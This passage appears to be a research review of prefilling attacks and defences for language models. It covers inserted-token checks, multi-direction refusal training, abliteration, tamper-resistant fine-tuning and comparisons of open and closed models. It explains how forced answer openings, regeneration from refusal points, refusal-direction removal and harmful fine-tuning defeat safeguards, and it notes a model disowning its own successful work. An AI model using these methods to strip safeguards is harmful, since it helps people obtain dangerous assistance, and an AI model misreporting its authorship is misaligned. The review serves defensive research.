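Later fine-tuning also weakens the protection. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the Gemma version on harmless instructions for 50 steps, and its refusal rate after 100 forced tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their Llama version lost less safety than the original model when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe. The two studies used different models and tests, but a company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers can't assume that the protection from deeper training will last.

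### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues add a check without changing the model. The check uses the special tokens that open the assistant's turn in the chat template. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests right after those tokens. If a program inserts them again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often refuses there too.

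In the simpler version, which needs no training, the program pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation so far, inserts the tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the new text contains a refusal, the program ends the answer. If not, it deletes the copy and the original answer continues.

The second version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It reads the model's activations at the inserted tokens, $a$, and computes a score

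$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that the researchers fitted once, on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. If the score is high enough, the program stops the answer. On held-out conversations this simple classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time. A classifier that read the activations at the last ordinary token of the answer did clearly worse.

The table compares several defences on Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures gives the range over four sets of harmful requests, and the second gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that were refused or flagged.

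| Defence | Refused after 500 forced tokens | Harmless questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Qi-style training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Inserted tokens, short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens, classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

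For the last four rows, the second column counts only what the check flagged. A user would also run into the model's own refusals, so the 0.4% adds to the 14.0%. Qi-style training didn't make Gemma refuse more here, which agrees with Coalson and Hong's result for the same model. On Llama-2 the team did find more needless refusals, as Coalson and Hong did.

The classifier's success may help explain why prefilling works. Researchers had already found that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, but they hadn't tested forced openings. Here, the classifier could still read the signal hundreds of tokens into a forced answer, and the signal became clearer as the answer went on. It was present even in a small DeepSeek model that seldom refused when the program inserted the tokens and let it continue. Evidently the model keeps writing even though it has the information it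 needs to stop, which would explain why Qi-style training needs so few examples.

Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because it reuses computation the model has already done. A separate safety model has to read the whole text again, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The check still lets a few harmful tokens through before it stops the answer, and whoever runs the model can switch it off. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend the method for operators who control the servers. These operators include the hosting companies that most people use to run the largest open-weight models. A host that wants to keep offering prefills could run such a check on every answer.

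### More than one way to refuse

Removing one direction from a model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing. Coalson and Hong call such a model "fail-open" because everything is permitted once one part fails. They designed their training method to keep a model refusing even when one part fails.

It works in rounds. In each round, a program searches for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and adds it to a list. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests while it removes every direction on the list from the activations. With $Q$ for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions, the removal is

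$$\tilde h = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

which extends the formula for removing one direction. If an activation is $(3, 4, 5)$ and the list covers the first two axes, the model has to manage with $(0, 0, 5)$. It can't fall back on its old ways of refusing, so it has to learn a new one. On harmless instructions, a second term in the objective keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the original. The researchers ran ten rounds per model, with 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones.

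In the finished Llama-3-8B, removing all ten listed directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. Several of the variant's directions could trigger refusals by themselves, but they all depended on each other.

The researchers tested their method and four others against the same six attacks on the same five models. The table gives averages over the models, and the XSTest averages come from the paper's results for each model.

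| Training method | Success over six attacks | XSTest questions answered | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Qi-style training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Attacks simulated in the input's numerical form (CAT) | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| Attacks simulated in the activations (LAT) | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| One refusal direction removed at random places (DeepRefusal) | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
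| Ten rounds of removal (Coalson and Hong) | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

The paper's own test found no statistically significant difference between 1.6% and 2.1%. The stronger result is that models trained with the new method reached this level while answering many more harmless questions. Part of that advantage comes from the training data, whose harmless requests included 200 other XSTest questions. Results also varied widely between models. After the ten rounds, Llama-2-7B answered only 46% of the XSTest questions, Gemma-2-9B 76% and Qwen2.5-14B 96%. The paper's figure of 88.5% for harmless requests averages XSTest with a set of ordinary instructions that nearly every model answers.

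None of the six attacks writes any part of the answer, so the 1.6% doesn't measure resistance to prefills. There is reason to expect less resistance to them, because the method's training examples all put the refusal at the start of the answer, as ordinary safety training does. The method gives a model more ways to refuse, but any protection against a forced opening would have to be a side effect. DeepRefusal does train with prefills, and combining the two ideas seems an obvious next step.

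The ten directions in the test were ones that the training itself had found, and an attacker who has the weights could search the finished model for others. Five of the ten directions in Llama-3-8B hardly responded to harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through some mechanism that no single direction captures. If so, that mechanism would be hard to find with the usual method of abliteration, but nobody yet knows what it is.

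### Examples in the prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can still add text before each conversation. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, gave nine open-weight models a few worked examples before the harmful request, then forced each answer to begin with six tokens of agreement.

Examples that simply refuse a harmful question gave little protection. The useful ones began by agreeing, then switched to refusing with a word such as "however". They show the model the situation it will face, much as Qi's training examples do, but without changing its weights. The table gives success rates, as scored by a trained judge model, for the version whose examples vary in wording.

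| Model and request set | No examples | Plain refusals | Agreement, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, AdvBench | 91.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Falcon-11B, AdvBench | 94.2% | 63.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna-13B, SorryBench | 64.4% | 67.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SorryBench | 42.0% | 51.6% | 37.3% |

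The effect is large for most models on AdvBench but mostly disappears on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the method is often sensitive to how closely the examples resemble the request. AdvBench requests are short and similar, so a few examples cover them well, but real requests vary more.

Combining the prefill with another jailbreak also removed much of the protection that the examples gave. With the examples in place, the prefill alone succeeded on 10% of a third set of requests to Vicuna-7B. The success rate rose to between 72% and 78% when the attacker added one of three well-known jailbreak prompts, which for instance forbid the model to refuse.

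The examples made most of the models refuse many harmless questions, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xue and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the method. The examples push the model towards refusing whatever the question is, much as forcing every answer to open with a refusal does. An attacker running the model at home would leave the examples out, so the method could only help a service that accepts prefills, and such a service has better options.

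### Can a model tell that someone else wrote its words?

A model that detected that someone else had started its answer could stop for that reason alone, whatever the text said. This is hard to test with harmful requests, because a model that breaks off may just be reacting to the harm. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used harmless preferences.

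Researchers collected 1,527 questions, such as whether one prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those to which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, as if the model had written it, in one of three places: in text marked as reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of the answer, or in a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written the earlier text itself.

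Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the forced texts, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. The paper averages the detection rate for forced texts with the recognition rate for the model's own texts, which gives about 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection depends heavily on how the question is asked, and with the most helpful version, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the forced reasoning.

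Noticing forced text didn't reliably lead the model to resist it. When the researchers forced the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 recognised the interference but went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without recognising the interference. Across all models, the correlation between noticing and resisting was only 0.08. A writing style unlike the model's own mainly affected whether it noticed, while an opinion unlike its own mainly affected whether it changed course. Examples of the model's own style made forced text harder for it to spot, which an attacker with enough of the model's genuine answers could exploit.

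Models also don't usually mention replaced text unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and told 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replaced text without being asked.

The evidence is harder to interpret for harmful text. When earlier turns showed an assistant doing something seriously wrong, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. But the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Claude behaving so badly, so they couldn't check how often it would disown its own misconduct. That check matters because, in their coding transcripts, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, and GPT-5.2 was more willing to accept work that had succeeded than work that had failed.

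Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, did use harmful requests. They prefilled ten open-weight models with openings tailored to each request where possible, let them finish the answer, and then asked: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Among requests where the prefill had changed the model's safety behaviour, the models said on average 25.3% of the time that they had meant it. Since a model might say yes to any such question, the team also asked it about answers written without interference, and took the difference:

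$$\Delta = P(\text{claims it} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claims it} \mid \text{prefill})$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest difference, 74.1 percentage points. It claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers as its own, compared with about 87% of the others. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference, or claimed the prefilled answers more often than the others.

Even the models that did well may not have recognized who wrote the text. When the forced opening was harmless and unrelated to the request, the difference on the Qwen models dropped to within one point of zero, so they had been reacting to harmful content. But on Gemma models, the difference was at least as large with harmless openings as with harmful ones. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with their response, the Qwen models with at least 8 billion parameters almost always answered no, with or without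 a prefill.

Removing the refusal direction from six of the models brought the difference to within six points of zero on each. Removing random directions also narrowed it on some models, so the refusal direction isn't the only factor. But a model's ability to disown a harmful answer seems to depend largely on the mechanism that produces refusals, so abliterating a model would damage both.

The team then trained nine of the models to answer the question about intent correctly. The models improved, at least those with 8 billion parameters or more. But prefilling then worked more often on most of the nine, by as much as 28.6 percentage points on Gemma-3-27B under one training method, even though the training never rewarded a harmful continuation. The researchers think this is probably because the same weights process the forced text and generate what follows it, so a change meant for the later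 question also affects the earlier answer. The skill also didn't carry over to the question about tampering. Training a model to report attacks could therefore make it easier to attack, and the researchers recommend an independent filter instead.

### When the attacker can redo the answer or edit the model

Tests of a trained defence usually force one opening per request and then let the model write freely. Someone who runs the model can keep trying, so a success rate of 4.5% on the first try would probably rise, as it does in other attacks that rely on repetition.

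An attacker gains more by regenerating from the point of refusal than by regenerating the whole answer. Suppose a deeply aligned model has three points in an answer at which it refuses 95% of the time. An attacker who generates complete answers gets past all three with probability $0.05^3$, or once in 8,000 tries. An attacker who keeps the text up to each refusal and regenerates only from there needs about 20 tries per point, or 60 short pieces. Each further refusal point multiplies the first attacker's expected number of tries by 20 but adds only about 20 to the second's. The coercion attack on Llama 2, which deletes each refusal and restarts with a less likely token, already works this way. Nobody seems to have tried it on the models with deeper training, so how well it would work against them is unknown.

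Editing the weights takes the fight away from the answer altogether. Some defences are meant for this case, and developers designed them to survive hostile fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the model during its safety training, and adjusts the original weights so that the tampered version would still prefer refusals. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. With $g_{\text{harm}}$ for the gradient on harmful data and $g_{\text{good}}$ for the gradient on harmless data, part of its objective is to minimise

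$$\cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{good}})$$

At a value of −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions. Each step that improves the model on harmful data then makes it worse at everything else, so the attacker ends up with a broken model.

Both methods assume that the attacker will train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two attacks that need no training, abliteration and a fixed prefill that agrees to the request without naming its topic. The table gives their success rates on Llama-3.1-8B.

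| Request set | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Original safety training | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Original safety training | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
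| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

The paper summarizes these results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, with the 16% coming from a smaller model with TAR. On this model, abliteration accounted for nearly all of the increase. Prefilling alone added at most nine points, though it added more on smaller models. This is a low estimate of what prefilling can do, because the opening used here, general agreement, was also among the weakest that Struppek and colleagues tried.

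The summary needs two corrections. First, TAR on HarmBench starts at 29%, not below 10%. Second, the team counted abliteration as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit, with different layers and strengths, produced a harmful answer, but allowed only one try without an attack. The extra tries may therefore explain some of the gain, but they can't explain most of it for SEAM on AdvBench, where a single version chosen in advance on other requests succeeded 84% of the time. For TAR on HarmBench, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search, so that result is best disregarded.

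*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper that describes the same two attacks with almost the same figures, concludes that these defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". Its results don't quite establish that, because abliteration disables refusal at every position in the answer. It would therefore also defeat a model whose refusals continued past the first few tokens but depended on one direction in its activations. The experiment does show that a defence against one way of removing refusals can leave a model highly vulnerable to another.

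TAR resisted best, but it also reduced the model's general ability the most. The original model scored 68.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects where guessing scores 25%. It scored 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Few people would choose to download a model that had lost so much ability, so a developer who wants it used has little reason to release it.

Kuo and colleagues also added abliteration to the training. At each step, they abliterate a copy of the model and train the original so that the copy would be bad at producing harmful answers. On Gemma-3-1B, this cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% and of prefilling from 20% to 5%, but refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning at about 77%. When combined with TAR, the rates were 67% for abliteration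 and 43% for fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights can use the easiest method that works, so the higher of the two rates is the better measure of each defense.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

Kuo and colleagues draw the conclusion that lasting protection has to remove the harmful knowledge itself, because a refusal only covers it up. An attack has to get past the refusal and then get something correct and useful out of the model:

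$$P(\text{useful harm}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{correct and useful} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

Every form of refusal training acts on the first factor, which someone who runs the model can push close to 1. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lowers the second factor, and no prefill, sampling setting or token bias can raise it much. Abliteration can't recover the material either, because the model never learned it.

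Filtering a model's training data helps less when the model can work out the missing material from the rest of its training. After Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell by only about a tenth, probably because general programming skill made up for most of what was missing. Filtering has the best chance of working on particular facts, such as a recipe or a list of suppliers, which should be harder to reconstruct.

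An attacker can still supply the missing knowledge by pasting documents into the prompt, connecting the model to a search engine or fine-tuning it on the removed material. All of these require the attacker to have the material, and fine-tuning requires enough of it to teach a subject. This is harder than finding a sentence that makes the model agree. But the developer has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and researchers who need the same biology or security knowledge for legitimate work lose it too.

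The usual attack success rate would barely show the effect of such a defence, because most judges don't check facts. To test it, researchers need to measure whether the answers are right.

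## How much of the gap between open and closed models is a gap in access?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with attacks, but it helped 99.6% of the time when researchers wrote the opening of its answers. If direct requests are the baseline, access explains nearly the whole difference between this model and a well-defended closed one. However, a public jailbreak that anyone could paste into a message worked on 100% of the requests, and with that as the baseline, access explains none of the difference. The size of the access gap therefore depends on which attacks one counts for someone who can only send messages, and on how closed models would behave under full control, which outsiders can't measure.

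### Splitting the gap in two

Write $r(m, a)$ for the share of harmful requests that model $m$ answers when the attacker has access $a$. Studies often compare an open-weight model under full control with a closed model behind its API. The difference has two parts:

$$r(\text{open}, \text{full}) - r(\text{closed}, \text{API}) = \underbrace{\big[r(\text{open}, \text{full}) - r(\text{open}, \text{API})\big]}_{\text{access gap}} + \underbrace{\big[r(\text{open}, \text{API}) - r(\text{closed}, \text{API})\big]}_{\text{gap at equal access}}$$

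"API" here means an interface that only takes messages. Some real APIs, including DeepSeek's, also offer prefilling, which gives users more control than messages alone but less than open weights. The access gap is how much an attacker gains on one model by controlling its output. The gap between two models at equal access comes from differences in their training and in the filters around them.

Suppose an open-weight model gives harmful answers to 99% of requests when the attacker fully controls generation and to 20% through an API, while a closed model gives them to 3%. Of the 96-percentage-point gap, 79 points come from access and 17 from training and filters.

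The equation holds for any numbers, because the term $r(\text{open}, \text{API})$ cancels out. But one can just as well go by way of the closed model:

$$r(\text{open}, \text{full}) - r(\text{closed}, \text{API}) = \big[r(\text{closed}, \text{full}) - r(\text{closed}, \text{API})\big] + \big[r(\text{open}, \text{full}) - r(\text{closed}, \text{full})\big]$$

Now the access gap is what an attacker would gain from full control of the closed model. If that control would get harmful answers to 99% of requests, access explains all 96 points. If it would get them to only 40%, access explains 37 points and the closed model's better training explains the other 59. The first equation gives 79 and 17 in both cases because it never uses the closed model's rate under full control. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a developer whose safety training survives full control from one that only withholds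 the controls.

### Partial views of a closed model

Measuring $r(\text{closed}, \text{full})$ would require being able to write any token of the model's answer, skip its reasoning and switch off every filter. The developer can do all of this, but outsiders can do only some of it.

FAR.AI had a similar problem in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safety measures. The researchers had no access to versions of closed models without those measures, so they estimated what the models knew from harmless chemistry questions that wouldn't trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15%. These rates are for the finished services, so they don't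 show what each model would have done without its safety measures.

Government testers sometimes get more access to closed models. When the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with leading American models, they tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the published scores measure how well the models could hack, not how often they refused. Switching off the safeguards also doesn't by itself let testers prefill the model's answer.

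Developers' fine-tuning services provide further partial evidence. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also by FAR.AI, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1 were all vulnerable to fine-tuning that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning is a deeper form of access than control of the output, because it changes the weights. The result therefore shows that refusal could be removed from those closed models, but not whether forcing a few words of the answer would have been enough.

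### What control of the output adds

The effect of access is much easier to measure on open-weight models, because one team can test the same model with and without control of its output. The table uses results from FAR.AI's three studies of prefilling.

| Open-weight model | What the attacker does with messages only | Success rate | Success rate with prefills | Access gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
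| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Asks directly | 0.3% | Up to 99.4% | Up to 99 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Asks directly | 0% | 99.6% | About 100 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Uses a public jailbreak | 100% | 99.6% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Asks 115 times | 83% | Close to 100% | At most 17 points |

The two rows for DeepSeek-V4-Pro describe the same model under the same prefill, but access accounts for all of the gap in one and none of it in the other. Direct requests measure how the model responds to someone who makes no effort to jailbreak it. Comparing them with a prefill therefore mixes two changes, because the attacker gains control over the start of the answer and also starts making an effort.

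A fairer definition gives the attacker the best available attack at each level of access. If $K(a)$ is the set of attacks that access $a$ allows and $s(m, k)$ is the success rate of attack $k$ on model $m$, then

$$r(m, a) = \max_{k \in K(a)} s(m, k)$$

Someone with full control can also send ordinary messages, so $K(\text{full})$ contains everything in $K(\text{API})$ and the access gap can't be negative. On this definition, the gap is zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It is unknown for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* compares the prefill only with direct requests. The 99-point difference is an upper limit, which a good jailbreak in the user's message would lower.

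DeepSeek-R1 has a small access gap because it is easy to jailbreak at every level of access. A large gap means that the developer's training is effective against people who only send messages.

The maximum is hard to measure because no team can try every attack. A team that spends a week on prefills and an afternoon on prompts will find a large access gap, while one that does the reverse may find none. Published access gaps therefore partly reflect how researchers divided their time.

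### Open and closed models at equal access

Comparing open and closed models at equal access requires tests that use only prompts and run on both. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched one such test, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation.

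The Index combines five evaluations. Four use public tests, and the company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to see whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Scale AI's *Fortress*, one of the public tests, has more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to get past a model's safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't do well by refusing everything, and a panel of language models scores the answers against criteria specific to each prompt.

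Artificial Analysis launched the Index with a list of risks that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than twenty other organisations, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Scale. The company says industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Several of the partners make, host or secure AI models, so they have an interest in which harms are included. That interest will matter more when the company adds disputed harms, because those in the current version are hardly controversial.

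The score can't be used in the equations above because it averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score about 83. A model that refused 85% and answered 95% would score about 88, even though it fails to refuse three times as many harmful requests. The refusal rate on harmful requests is the figure to compare when measuring the gap at equal access.

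Even the refusal rates come from different test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup suits its purpose of imitating what a motivated attacker could do with each model. But if closed models come out ahead, the reason could be better training, the filters or both.

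The launch article separates refusals by the model from refusals by the API. Suppose a closed service receives 100 harmful requests. Its API blocks 30, the model refuses 65, and the other 5 get harmful answers. Without the filter, the rate of harmful answers would be somewhere between 5% and 35%, depending on what the model would have done with the 30 blocked requests. If the filter reads answers, the rate would probably be close to 35%, since the filter mostly blocks text that the model has already written. If it reads requests, the model might have refused all 30 anyway. The filter could therefore account for all of the gap between this service and an open-weight model that answers 35% of the same requests, or almost none of it.

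Another recent comparison covers AI agents, which use tools to act on their own. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that an independent tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, and that open-weight models did worst.

Closed models also differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four closed models under identical conditions, using attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results.

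| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 attacks built with expert help | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak for the model, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks this program can assemble would be, though some may still exist. The program covers only known techniques, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that FAR.AI deliberately held some back, so a skilled attacker with a new idea might do better.

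The public jailbreak succeeded on 100% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on more than 75% of requests in any area, since one that did would have counted as universal. For a single reusable prompt, the gap at equal access between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and these two models is at least 25 points, and probably much more. The gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 is less than 25 points. These limits are approximate because the two tests used different requests and probably different judges. But they suggest that the developer matters more than whether the weights are public, at least when attackers can only send messages.

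The gap at equal access also varies with the subject. Kimi K3 helped develop software exploits and attack networks without pushback, according to The Decoder. NIST, the US standards agency to which the American centre belongs, also reports that the model's safeguards allow help with developing exploits. This help did not require prefilling. Where a developer hasn't trained a model to refuse, users have no refusal to bypass, so there is no access gap.

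### Prefilling and abliteration compared

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusal direction, an edit called abliteration, and anyone can then use the model like an ordinary chatbot without having to jailbreak each answer. If prefilling achieves about as much as abliteration, most of the access gap comes from control of the output, and hiding the weights would help little without also restricting that control.

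Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration on three models. They sent each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, to an abliterated version of each model. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from each method and had GPT-5.2 choose the better one based on clarity, completeness and depth. They showed it each pair in both orders so that the order wouldn't influence the result.

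| Model | Abliterated | Best single kind of prefill | Any of the 115 prefills | Whose answers GPT-5.2 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.3% | 92.2% (reasoning left empty) | At least 99% | Prefilled, in 86.9% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | Over 90% | Close to 100% | Abliterated, in 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75% | Abliterated, in 92.2% |

The researchers conclude that abliteration roughly matches what an attacker can achieve with all 115 prefills, but that comparison gives prefilling 23 times as many tries. It is fairer to compare abliteration with the best single kind of prefill, since both get five tries per request. On that basis the methods are close for two of the models, but abliteration is far ahead on Qwen3-Next Thinking. However, the tailored prefill with the reasoning ended early reached 83.8% on that model, slightly more than abliteration.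 An attacker who controls only the output can therefore match abliteration, but has to study the model first.

The quality ratings differ more between models than the success rates do. Prefilling should benefit from having its best answer picked from up to 115, compared with five for abliteration, which may explain part of its lead on GPT-OSS. The abliterated Qwen models won despite having fewer answers, which makes their results more striking. With the tailored prefill, GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled answers from Qwen3-Next Thinking in 28.5% of cases, up from about 8%. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and note that abliteration may damage a model's general abilities, which they didn't measure here.

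*The Safety Gap Toolkit* takes up the question of ability. Its researchers, from FAR.AI, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. They estimate these capabilities by multiplying two measurements:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}$$

The compliance rate comes from 1,111 harmful questions, written by a language model, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy comes from a multiple-choice test with harmless questions on the same subjects. The program reads the probabilities of the four answer letters directly, so a model that would otherwise refuse still gets a score. The team measured compliance and accuracy separately because realistic weapons questions with correct answers would themselves be dangerous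 to publish.

The researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of different sizes by abliteration or by fine-tuning on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that safety training had not altered the models' knowledge. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while abliteration left it about the same.

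Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. If every size reached 95% compliance, effective capability would rise from 52% to 81%. These figures understate the increase, because guessing scores 25% on such a test. Corrected for guessing, accuracy is 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, so effective capability would double, from 38% to 76%. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling succeeds about equally often on small and large models, so the attack is more dangerous on larger models because their answers are more accurate.

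The researchers acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy. They assume that a model that can correctly answer a harmless question can also give good instructions in response to a harmful one, and they test just two model families with fairly basic safety training. They also compare the altered models with originals that receive direct requests, so, as in the prefill studies, part of the gap might disappear if the originals were given good jailbreak prompts.

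Abliteration has become much easier since 2024. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. A program called Heretic does the whole edit from two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once required a senior employee at a leading AI lab but can now be done on a laptop that costs about $400. The number of listings doesn't show how many people use the models, and many of the listed models are probably variants of the same few originals.

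For small models, an attacker has little need to prefill, since someone has already published a version that doesn't refuse. Prefilling matters most for models that few people can edit. The Toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end graphics chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly ten times that size. An attacker who rents it from a hosting company can't change its weights, but may be able to write the start of its answers.

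### Would closed models fail if someone opened them?

Much of the evidence suggests that closed models would also be easy to jailbreak if attackers had the same access to them as to open ones. In 2024, researchers who attacked Claude 3 Opus raised their success rate from 0% to 100% by using a prefill instead of an optimised string. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time when it was forced to start with 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The fine-tuning results for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro also support this conclusion.

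OpenAI makes both open and closed models, so its open gpt-oss models are also relevant. They resisted general prefills in their reasoning but failed on at least 99% of requests when the researchers left the reasoning empty. OpenAI's closed reasoning models may share this weakness if OpenAI trained them in a similar way. It had a reason to train its open-weight models more carefully, because it can't filter their answers, but it also had a reason to put more effort into its main products. It's unclear which mattered more.

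The counterargument is that all this evidence is old, partial or both. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, and the attack on Claude 3 Opus relied on a strong prompt template as well as the prefill. A plain prefill succeeded on 4.0% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though a filter may have lowered that rate. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking partly resist general prefills, which shows that safety training has improved. Both are open-weight models, so a closed developer with more money and more data on real attacks may have made more progress.

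This second argument is limited for two reasons. Tailored prefills worked against both of those models, and someone with full control of a closed model could write such prefills too. Developers of closed models also have less reason to train against prefilling when their customers can't do it. A company whose API rejects prefills can protect its service more cheaply by improving its filters than by training the model to recover from them.

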